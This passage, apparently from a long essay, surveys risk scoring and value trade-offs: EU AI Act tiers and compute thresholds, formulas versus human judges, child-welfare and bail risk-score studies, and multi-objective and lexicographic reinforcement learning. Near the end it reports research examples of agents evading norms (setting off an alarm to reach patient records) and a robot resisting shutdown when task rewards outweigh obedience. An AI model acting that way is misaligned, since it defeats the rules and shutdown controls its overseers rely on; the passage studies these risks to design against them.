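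| High risk | A use on a list, such as hiring or deciding visa applications, or a safety role in certain regulated products | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other checks |
| Transparency risk | Talking to people, or producing deepfakes | People must be told that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Few or no specific duties |

The tiers overlap a little. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to tell them that it is a machine.

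Canada's visa tool would probably be classified differently in Europe, where the high-risk list includes AI that helps authorities to examine visa applications. A provider can claim an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. If the exception doesn't apply, the system is high-risk because it helps to decide who gets a visa, and good data handling, such as encryption, can't offset that.

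The work-permit tool, however, would probably fall outside the Act, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. IRCC staff wrote all of the tool's rules and used no machine learning to build it. Canada's directive covers both tools. Applicants have much the same interest in a fair decision from either tool, so the gap in the Act's coverage comes from the EU's definition of AI, and adding more tiers would not close it.

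The original list of prohibited practices has applied since February 2025. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that undress people in images, starting on 2 December 2026. A hiring system can therefore be on the high-risk list now but have no high-risk duties for another year.

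### Can rights come in degrees?

The campaign group Access Now objected to the whole approach in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021), before the Commission proposed the Act. On this view, people have rights whatever the level of risk, and a company shouldn't be able to reduce its obligations by arguing that a violation is unlikely or mild. If a hiring system rejects a woman because of her sex, the wrong to her is just as serious even if the system treats most applicants fairly.

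Defenders of risk tiers usually appeal to proportionality. European law already allows governments to limit most rights if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Judges who apply this test consider how serious an interference is, so they already treat interference with rights as a matter of degree. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, and a tier of outright prohibitions suits them.

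Defenders can also point out that the Act's risk levels determine what precautions a company must take without changing people's rights. A company must do more paperwork for a hiring system than for a spam filter, but discrimination law applies to both. According to the Act's preamble, a high-risk classification doesn't make a use lawful under other EU laws. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help someone who was wronged by a minimal-risk system and can't prove what happened. The duty to keep records, which might have given her the evidence, applies only to high-risk systems.

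In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the Act isn't risk-based enough because it lacks a proper comparison of risks with benefits and fixes its categories in advance. A system that helps ambulance dispatchers find the most urgent calls counts as high-risk because of what it does, even if it saves many lives and dispatchers do worse without it.

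The Act does take some account of benefits. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits, among other factors. Lawmakers also weighed benefits when they wrote the exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for certain missing people, though the practice is otherwise prohibited. The main restriction is that a company can't offset the risks of its own system with benefits it has estimated itself. That seems reasonable for a tier that leads to checks instead of a ban, since the ambulance service can still have its software. The drawback is that some useful systems don't get built because the checks are too expensive.

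The closed categories are harder to defend. The high-risk list has eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission alone can add new uses within these areas, but adding a ninth area requires new legislation. Until then, an equally dangerous use outside the eight areas stays in a lower tier. Within an area, the tier doesn't depend on scale, so software that ranks job applicants for a small café is in the same tier as software that ranks them for the largest employer in Europe.

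The main argument for accepting this is legal certainty. A company can read the list before it builds anything and know, in most cases, which duties it will have. With a score like Canada's, it would have to predict how a regulator would judge dozens of answers, and it would have a strong incentive to answer favourably. The exception for harmless uses reduces this certainty somewhat, because providers assess for themselves whether their systems pose a significant risk, though they must document the assessment.

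Some critics prefer finer grading. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing particular scenarios, including who is exposed and how vulnerable they are, and then testing whether the rules are proportionate. This would separate the café from the large employer, but it would also bring back much of the judgment that lists are meant to avoid and add to the worry about treating rights as matters of degree. The Act takes a middle course by assigning a tier and also requiring some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on rights under Article 27.

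### A threshold made of computing power

The large models behind chatbots and agents have no single use, so the EU's Act classifies them by capability rather than by use. It singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

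This trigger uses one number, training compute, as a stand-in for capability, and capability as a stand-in for danger. It isn't a moral risk score, because it combines no ratings and doesn't weigh anyone's rights. It is attractive because developers can estimate the compute before training begins, which they have to do anyway to budget for it, and because nobody has to agree on how to weigh a cyberattack against a loss of privacy.

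The weakness of a compute threshold is that the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Suppose a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations is over the threshold, and better methods then cut the compute needed for the same abilities to a tenth. A new model with those abilities needs only $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and falls below the threshold, though it can do just as much harm.

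Better algorithms have contributed substantially to the growth in what models can do, so a compute threshold can miss capable models. Developers also often don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders can't reliably check which side of the threshold a model is on. This makes compute less attractive as a way to sort models.

Lawmakers don't agree on the compute threshold either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

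A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The tier is supposed to capture the most advanced ones, but a model that crossed $10^{25}$ operations two years ago may now be far behind them.

In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can change the threshold or place a smaller model in the tier. When deciding whether to add a smaller model, the Commission considers criteria that include test results and the number of users. The Act doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so the Commission would have to judge whether a little-used model with alarming test results belongs in the tier more than a weaker one that millions of people use every day.

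## Does a single score improve human decisions?

When the Commission considers a model's test results and its number of users without fixed weights, officials have to combine the evidence in their heads. Psychologists have compared this kind of judgment with formulas since the 1950s. In prediction tasks, the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert studies the information and forms a judgment, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed rule turns the same information into an answer. A university could use both methods to predict which graduate students its professors will rate highly, then check a few years later which was more accurate.

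*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 comparisons of human judgement with mechanical prediction and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour, found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. It had no large advantage in more than half of them, but a formula that only matches an expert still costs less to use and gives the same answer for the same inputs.

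The formula doesn't need good weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) found that weighted sums predict better than clinical intuition even when they are "improper", meaning that their weights, which may all be equal, weren't chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible. One example, which Harford (2026) retells in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, predicts whether a marriage is happy by subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. In a small data set, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

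Some simple mathematics explains why equal weights do so well. Suppose the best formula is $2x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are ratings with the same spread, but someone uses $x + y$ instead. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two ratings, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{3(1+\rho)}{\sqrt{(5+4\rho)(2+2\rho)}}$$

When a score adds two equally weighted ratings with the same variance, halving one weight hardly matters. The new score's correlation with the original is about 0.95 if the ratings are uncorrelated and 0.98 if their correlation, $\rho$, is 0.5. Weights fitted to a sample also reflect chance patterns in that sample. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's conclusion that equal weights are likely to predict new cases just as accurately as fitted ones.

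The result is less reassuring when the ratings are negatively correlated. If $\rho$ is −0.8, the correlation between the two scores falls to 0.71. Moral choices are often like this, because once people have discarded the options that are worse in every way, the safer remaining options tend to be less fair or to have some other drawback. The choice of weights then matters more, as it did for the hospital's requests A and B.

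### Inconsistent judges

Experts also do badly because they are inconsistent and often unaware of how they decide. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on judges. Judges who set bail claim to consider many factors, but an early study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best described how 75.5% of participants made bail decisions. American federal courts have tests of up to thirteen factors for deciding whether a trademark will confuse consumers, but appear to use two. In asylum cases, outcomes vary enormously between judges even when courts assign the cases at random.

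Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared bail judges with a machine-learning model. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did, probably because it applied their general policy without the distractions of individual cases.

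### No outcome to check against

Meehl's comparison works only if both methods predict the same outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues could make this comparison because the judges in their data were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. At sentencing, a judge also considers what the offender deserves. If she spares a young man prison despite his high score and he reoffends, the score predicted correctly, but this doesn't prove that she should have imprisoned him. Similarly, no later event will show the hospital whether consent should have had a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. Even when there is an outcome to predict, designers can choose the wrong one, as they did when they used the cost of care as a proxy for illness.

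Dawes also discussed using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police, which is a decision rather than a prediction. Researchers can test how well a bullet stops an attacker and how badly it injures people, but they can't test how much weight each should get. Evidence that equal weights predict grades or happy marriages therefore doesn't support using them here.

The case for consistency does carry over. If an office has agreed on its weights, a formula will apply them the same way at the start and end of a long day. This matters because two families with the same facts have a claim to the same answer, which is a simpler reason than avoiding a money pump. But a formula with a bad weight is just as consistent. The research therefore supports using a formula for the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle where the weights should come from.

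### How a score can change the weight of risk

In most public services, a person sees the score and then decides. Supporters usually assume that the score improves her estimate of the risk without affecting her other aims. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half dealt with criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest with applicants for government home-improvement loans. Risk is only one consideration in either task. A court must also protect defendants' liberty, and a public lender exists partly to help people whom banks turn down.

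Someone who rejects more applicants after seeing scores may think the applicants are riskier, or she may have become less willing to accept the same risk. Comparing decisions made with and without a score wouldn't show which. Green and Chen therefore asked a quarter of the participants to estimate risks and the rest to make decisions about the same pool of people. Half of each group saw scores. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived, because asking the decision-makers to estimate it would have drawn their attention to risk and biased their decisions.

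The scores made participants' estimates of risk more accurate in both tasks. For loans, they also lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have reduced rejections, but participants rejected 22.1% of applicants without the score and 23.1% with it. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. The simulated rejection rate was 14.9% when the score changed only the estimates of risk, and 23.2% when it also changed how participants responded to risk.

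In the pretrial task, the score made participants react more strongly to differences in risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulation, this change in how people treated risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them by 1.9 points. Participants seemed unaware of the change, since those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

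Another possible explanation for the loan result is that the decision-makers partly ignored the score. They had less reason to follow it than the people who estimated risks, who earned a bonus for accuracy. If the decision-makers did partly ignore it, their rejection rate would have stayed level, and this would have appeared in the analysis as extra caution. Ignoring the score can't fully explain the pretrial result, because the score clearly changed decisions in that task. Still, the participants were laypeople deciding about 30 strangers in about twenty minutes, with no consequences for anyone.

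### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Trained staff working on real cases had more information to use. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-abuse hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The score reflected the chance that a child would later go into foster care or be the subject of another report. The workers decided whether to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with a foster-care score of 18 or more.

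The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the calculation, so workers had sometimes seen wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers did take the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score required approval to close, up from 58% before. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a case that should have required approval as they were when the displayed score was correct.

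Even a "correct" score is only a prediction, so departing from a wrong score doesn't prove that a worker was right. Later events give some support to the workers' decisions. Among the families they investigated in the 11-to-15 band, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases flagged as needing approval to close, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

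De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could correct the scores because they heard the call, could still read the original records, and had learned the job before the tool was introduced. The study is therefore good evidence for showing a score alongside the records, but much weaker evidence for replacing the records with the score or for hiring people who have never worked without one.

### Field trials since 2025

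Later studies of child protection are more encouraging than Green and Chen's experiment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. The teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a score for the risk of foster care, but only for randomly chosen families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams carried out no more investigations than before and didn't investigate high-scoring children more often.

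The teams' discussion notes suggest an explanation. The score summarised each family's history but didn't use the new allegation. Teams with the score wrote more about what it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them the effort of piecing together the history. In this setting, it seems to have helped teams pay attention to other considerations. The evidence is promising but not overwhelming, since the combined index of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046.

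Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized 4,752 child welfare referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps didn't widen. Fewer reports are a good result, but they don't measure the harm to a child of being separated from her parents, which a focus on risk might lead people to overlook.

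Elsewhere, the score had little effect on decisions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams that had a score looked at it only after their first discussion. They welcomed scores that matched their own view and gave little weight to middling ones, such as a 12 that one worker called "a very neutral number". When they disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it relied too much on the past. Scores changed only two decisions, both towards doing more about the report.

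The pattern is similar in courts. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score for pretrial release. Showing a judge its recommendations did not significantly change the judge's errors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judge did, so the judge had little to gain by following them.

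Unlike Green and Chen's test, none of these field studies measures how people treat the same perceived risk with and without a score. But they show that a score's effect depends heavily on what else people see and when they see it.

### When the number displaces the aim

People can also give less weight to considerations described in words when others are given as numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Linda Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants chose between options, such as two employees, that were each better on a different quality. When only one of these qualities was given as a number, they tended to favour the option that did better on it. Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* applies this to a patient with terminal cancer, who may give too much weight to life expectancy because quality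 of life is harder to express as a number.

People may give less weight to a consideration without a number than to one with a number. This is a problem for a form that prints a harm score of 40 next to a written note about consent, but it also gives designers a reason to rate consent.

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) define commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric" and analyse it as a form of power. Whoever chooses the metric settles what is relevant before the argument starts. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. Many Yavapai objected to putting any price on the land, however high, because they did not regard it as something to trade.

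Metrics can also change what people do and what they care about. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) discusses "reactivity" in higher education, where universities change their behavior in response to rankings. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change called value capture, in which a person starts with rich aims that are hard to put into words, an institution offers a simpler version, usually a number, and she comes to reason in terms of that version instead. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to be healthier may end up caring about her step count even when her knees hurt. Numbers are attractive partly because anyone can read them without knowing the context, but they leave out the context that made the original aim suit her life.

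A child-protection office could be captured in this way if its staff stopped asking whether a family needed help and cared only about the score. There is little sign of this so far. The workers in Douglas County complained about what the score left out. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia relied less on a sentencing score as time passed. Green and Chen's participants gave risk more weight without coming to believe that it deserved more, so their values hadn't changed in the way Nguyen describes.

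Capture seems more likely when people's own standing depends on the number, as a university's standing depends on its ranking. An advisory score can start to affect its users' standing too. One team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score".

### Are published weights easier to challenge?

Defenders of scores can reply that people trade off considerations whether or not they write down the weights. A court that lists thirteen factors and uses two is also weighting them, but litigants can't challenge weights that nobody has stated. The old lung rules gave distance a large weight that nobody had chosen or stated. The new formula's weights were written down, so Sinha could read them and propose others. Refusing to price the Yavapai's land would not have prevented a trade-off, because the government still had to decide whether to build the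 dam.

This is a strong reply to the view that unaided judgment keeps every consideration intact, but it depends on the weights being public. The company that sells COMPAS, a well-known criminal-risk score, publishes little about how the score works. In the Colorado trial, the full list of possible inputs was public, but the designers had agreed with the county not to reveal which ones the model used.

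Besides setting weights, designers make moral choices about which information to use. In Allegheny County, they defended using information about disability because it might improve accuracy, while critics quoted in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) saw a value judgment that others could dispute. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that treats such design decisions as policy made outside democratic oversight. But critics could dispute this choice only because outsiders could examine it, which they can't do when a hotline worker privately thinks disabled parents are less capable.

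Publishing a formula reveals most about how decisions are made when the formula alone determines them. In lung allocation, the score sets the order of patients, and anyone can compare that order with the offers hospitals receive. When a score is only advisory, the person who reads it also applies her own weights. Even if Green and Chen had published every detail of their loan model, an applicant would not have known that seeing the score might make officials less willing to lend. To find that out, an agency would have to record its staff's own estimates of risk and compare their decisions with and without the score.

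Published weights also help some objectors more than others. A patient who thinks blood type should count for more can ask for a larger weight. The Yavapai objected to having a number at all, and a public formula gives people like them no way to register that objection.

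## Which decision rules keep considerations separate?

The Yavapai objected to setting any price at all, so a formula with better weights would not have satisfied them. Some decision rules have no weights that set how much of one consideration makes up for a loss in another, and others use such weights only after other checks. In the example of the clinic with one course of painkiller, plan A is worth (10, 0), meaning ten pain-free days for the first patient and none for the second. Plan B is worth (0, 10), and plan C, which splits the course, is worth (4, 4). No weighted sum selects C. The five rules below give four different answers to this case.

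| Rule | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum on every consideration | Keep plans that give each patient at least 3 days | C |
| Lexical priority | Maximise the first patient's days, and use the second patient's only to break ties | A |
| Best worst rating | Maximise the smaller of the two gains | C |
| Pareto-optimal set | Keep every plan that no other plan dominates | A, B and C |
| Outranking, with a veto at 5 days | Keep every plan that no other plan outranks | A and B |

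### How each rule fails

Setting a minimum for every consideration leaves only the plans with $x_i \ge m_i$ for each patient $i$, where $x_i$ is the patient's gain and $m_i$ is the minimum. If the clinic had required five days each, no plan would have passed, and the rule doesn't specify what to do then. If it had required zero, all three would have passed, and the clinic would have needed another rule to choose among them. The rule also doesn't account for how narrowly a plan fails, so it excludes a plan worth 2.9 days to one patient and 30 to the other but allows one worth 3 days to each.

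Under lexical priority, a trivial gain on the first consideration can decide the choice. Plan A would still win against a plan worth 9.9 days to the first patient and 100 to the second. If ratings are fine-grained enough, exact ties almost never happen, so the second consideration hardly ever counts.

AI researchers have tried to relax this rule since the 1990s, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) summarises their work. In 1998, Gábor and colleagues added a threshold to the higher objective. In the clinic's case, the rule would first compare $\min(x_1, t)$, where $t$ is the threshold, so the first patient's days beyond $t$ would not count. With a threshold of four days, A and C tie on the first patient and C wins on the second, but with a threshold of five, A wins again.

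Wray and colleagues later let an agent give up a specified amount of a higher objective to do better on a lower one. If the clinic accepts a loss of up to six days for the first patient, it picks C, but if it accepts a loss of ten, it picks B, which gives the higher-priority patient nothing. A tolerance can also make the choice depend on options the clinic doesn't choose. Suppose the tolerance is two days and the plans are worth (4, 0), (2.5, 1) and (1, 2). The clinic picks (2.5, 1). If (4, 0) becomes unavailable, the best result for the first patient falls to 2.5 days, so (1, 2) comes within the tolerance and the clinic switches to it.

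The best-worst-rating rule, or maximin, selects the plan with the largest $\min(x_1, x_2)$. It prefers C to a plan worth (3.9, 100), so here too a trivial gain can decide the choice, in this case a gain for whoever is worst off. The rule also needs a common scale to identify the worst rating. That is easy with pain-free days, but much harder when the hospital must decide whether a consent rating of 80 is worse than a harm rating of 70. Maximin prevents good ratings from offsetting the worst one, but it still requires comparing different considerations.

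Keeping every Pareto-optimal option requires no common scale, but it often leaves too many options. If a hundred options have random, independent ratings, on average about 5 are Pareto-optimal with two considerations, 14 with three, and 44 with five.

Outranking methods work more like voting. Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, developed the best-known family, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In a simple version, option $a$ outranks option $b$ if

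$$\sum_{i:\,a_i \ge b_i} w_i \ge c \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_i - a_i \le v \ \text{ for every } i$$

The considerations on which $a$ is at least as good as $b$ must have a combined weight of at least $c$, and $b$ must not be ahead by more than the veto limit $v$ on any consideration. The better option on a consideration gets its full weight, whether it leads by a day or a year, so a huge lead on one consideration can't make up for being worse on the others.

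The table uses equal weights, a $c$ of one half and a $v$ of five days. A outranks C because C is only four days ahead for the second patient, but C doesn't outrank A because A is six days ahead for the first. B outranks C in the same way. A and B are each ten days ahead for one patient, so neither outranks the other and the method classes them as incomparable.

This verdict is more accurate than a tie at 5 points each, but the method discards C, the only plan that helps both patients. With a veto at three days, every pair would be incomparable and C would remain. Outranking can also produce cycles. If three options are worth (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), and an option needs two-thirds of the weight to outrank another, the first outranks the second, the second outranks the third, and the third outranks the first.

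### Learning from a list of rewards

A self-driving car or a robot faces long sequences of choices, so it has to learn or compute a whole policy. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, one for each objective. Each policy has an expected total reward for each objective. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using such a list to keep ethical trade-offs explicit.

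An algorithm can find the Pareto-optimal policies by working backwards. Suppose a care robot will treat two patients today and tomorrow, and its best options for tomorrow are worth (6, 0) and (0, 6) to the two patients. Today it can use treatment X, worth (4, 0), treatment Y, worth (1, 3), or treatment Z, worth (0, 2). The possible totals are (10, 0) and (4, 6) with X, (7, 3) and (1, 9) with Y, and (6, 2) and (0, 8) with Z. The algorithm drops both totals for Z because each is worse for both patients than one of Y's. It keeps the other four and repeats the process for the day before. The list can grow quickly, which is a drawback of not choosing weights early.

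Some methods learn a single policy, usually by first combining the rewards into one number. *TREX* (2026) contrasts these with methods that learn a set of policies, so that people can choose one later according to their preferences. Designers who use a weighted sum often adjust the weights by trial and error until the agent behaves well. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns that a reward tuned this way may suit only one learning algorithm and its settings. It cites a 2023 study in which the ranking of reward functions changed almost completely when the learning setup changed.

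Constrained and lexicographic methods both protect one objective from the others. Let $V_r$ be a policy's expected reward and $V_c$ its expected safety cost. A constrained method maximises $V_r$ among policies with $V_c \le \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a fixed safety budget. A strictly lexicographic method first finds the lowest possible $V_c$ and then maximises $V_r$ among the policies that achieve it.

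Suppose a delivery robot can drive slowly, with 1 collision per 10,000 trips and 10 deliveries a day, or fast, with 3 collisions per 10,000 trips and 14 deliveries a day. If the budget is 3 collisions, the constrained method picks the fast policy, because being safer than the budget requires doesn't count in a policy's favor. The lexicographic method picks the slow one, and would even if driving fast added only 0.001 collisions. If no policy has fewer than 4 collisions, the constrained method has no solution, while the lexicographic method still picks the safest policy available.

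Current systems often mix the two. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on existing recordings so it doesn't have to learn by crashing. The agent first learns to reduce the safety cost and then to raise its reward. The paper's example is a car that should put avoiding collisions first, traffic rules second, and fuel efficiency or comfort last. On a standard set of robotics and driving tasks, LexiSafe had fewer safety violations and performed better than constrained methods.

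Yang and colleagues describe safety as a non-negotiable priority, but their definition allows the second stage to select any policy within the safety budget. A policy that uses the whole budget therefore beats a safer one that earns slightly less reward. Training is lexicographic, but the goal is the same as in a constrained method. The second stage also penalises unsafe behaviour, using a weight that rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent is below it.

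If a robot has to satisfy several constraints of equal standing, there may be no policy that satisfies them all. *LPPG-RL* (2025) instead ranks the constraints and, at each training step, searches for a policy change that respects the higher priorities first. Designers can also enforce a priority outside the learning process by deleting forbidden actions before the agent picks one. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, such methods can put safety first whenever the agent acts, even while it is still learning. By contrast, the lexicographic algorithms that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 provably converge under certain assumptions but don't guarantee safety during learning.

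A strict rule can also give an agent a reason to escape it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines a learning agent with software advisers that work out which norms apply in a situation. Alcaraz warns of "norm avoidance", in which the agent gets around the norms. For example, an agent that may open a patient's records only in an emergency might set off the alarm to get access. It would then have broken no rule about records, so giving that rule priority over the agent's task would not help.

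### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Two options may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) argues that an agent built to optimise can't recognise this situation. A weighted sum always produces a winner or an exact tie. Pareto optimisation keeps both options, but it also keeps many pairs that are easy to rank. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, since the cake is better on one objective. Pareto optimisation also can't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones, because in both cases each option is better on something.

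Wang argues that designers can't reliably detect hard choices by watching for hesitation, because an agent may give two actions a 50% probability each when they are tied or when it doesn't know the facts. An agent also can't reliably learn which choices are hard from what people choose. Someone who visits Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after long thought, and the agent would see the same booking in each case.

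Wang's remedy is to use several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. The agent acts on an option if every model scores it highest, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first patient, the models differ on whether A or B scores higher. This automates what the hospital's office did when it varied its weights to see whether the order of two requests changed.

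The remedy would still leave out C. Each model is a weighted sum, so A or B always scores highest, and the agent would ask a doctor to choose between those two. To include C, the designers would have to add a model with a different formula, such as maximin, or give the doctor the whole Pareto-optimal set.

The result also depends on the range of weights. If B were worth only eight days, models with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 would still disagree, but models with weights from 0.45 to 0.55 would all favour A. Wang says the weights should represent permissible ways to balance the objectives, rather than guesses about a single correct balance, but the models would disagree in the same way in either case. The agent can report that the choice is sensitive to the weights, but it can't settle whether that makes the options incommensurable, because that depends on the philosophical dispute about hard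 comparisons.

Wang offers the proposal as a conceptual exploration and hasn't tested it. Running several models would probably be slower and more expensive than running one, and it would be of little use in a car that has to brake immediately.

An agent can recognise a hard choice without being able to resolve it, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Sartre's student might do this by deciding what kind of person to be. No known technology lets an AI agent rethink its objectives as people do, and Wang doubts that giving agents this ability would be wise, since they might adopt goals that conflict with ours. An agent could instead ask a person or pick at random. Picking at random is fast and may be fair, but it seems wrong for choices as grave as the student's.

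The argument is most convincing for software that explicitly maximises something, such as a car's trajectory planner. Wang concedes that it may not apply directly to language models, which can discuss several objectives and call a choice hard. Wang thinks they play the role of a decision-maker without weighing the objectives. That may be right, but for a hospital that uses such an agent, it matters more whether the agent stops and asks in the right cases. Researchers can test this without settling whether the agent weighs objectives internally.

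### Priority that no total can outweigh

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues proposed giving AI agents both incomplete preferences and some priorities that count infinitely more than others. The agent represents incomplete preferences with several utility functions and keeps a set of acceptable options. It can keep every option that no other option dominates, which leaves A, B and C, or only those that are best on at least one utility function, which leaves A and B. If neither its own plan nor the person's current plan dominates the other, the agent can leave the decision to the person.

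The infinite priority is meant for commands such as shutting down. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for obeying a shutdown command and 3 points for every task it completes. If ignoring the command lets it complete 34 more tasks, it gets 102 points. A larger reward for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite reward also fails, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so better work wouldn't raise the robot's score. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use two numbers in strict order, obedience first and tasks second, much as Shakerinava and colleagues do for disasters.

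They doubt that a robot would learn this priority reliably from examples of what people prefer. If the examples don't record whether anyone had given the command, the robot learns whichever response was more common. It may then resist being shut down because people usually wanted it to keep working. They suggest building the priority in and letting the robot learn only how to value its tasks.

Infinite priority is much harder to apply to "do not kill". A robot that put this rule above everything else might refuse to drive to get coffee, since any trip could kill someone. Benavoli and colleagues think infinite priority is more manageable for a shutdown command, because the command is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

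That holds if the first number records only whether the robot obeys a command it has received. If it recorded the probability of obeying future commands, the robot could spend all its time making tiny improvements to its microphone to hear commands better, and never fetch the coffee. This kind of priority is safest when the higher consideration has a yes-or-no answer.

### Two scores that seem to keep things apart

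*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, February 2026) describes a method that sounds like a version of maximin. The method borrows from finance, where "expected shortfall" is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. During training, it penalises a model for the cases with the worst ethics scores.

But each ethics score is already a weighted sum of the severity, usefulness and duration of the consequences, the intention behind the act, and the principles it upholds or violates. The method therefore protects the cases with the worst totals, not the worst-rated consideration in each case. With equal weights, the clinic's plans A and B would get 5 points and C would get 4, so the method would rank C as morally worst.

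Aijaz and colleagues tested the method on 770 graduate applications and 32,582 loan applications. A neural network for admissions was 98.3% accurate without the penalty. Its accuracy fell to 97.4% when the penalty covered the worst 5% of cases and to 94.1% when it covered the worst 8%. For loans, the corresponding accuracies were 91.9%, 91.0% and 89.0%.

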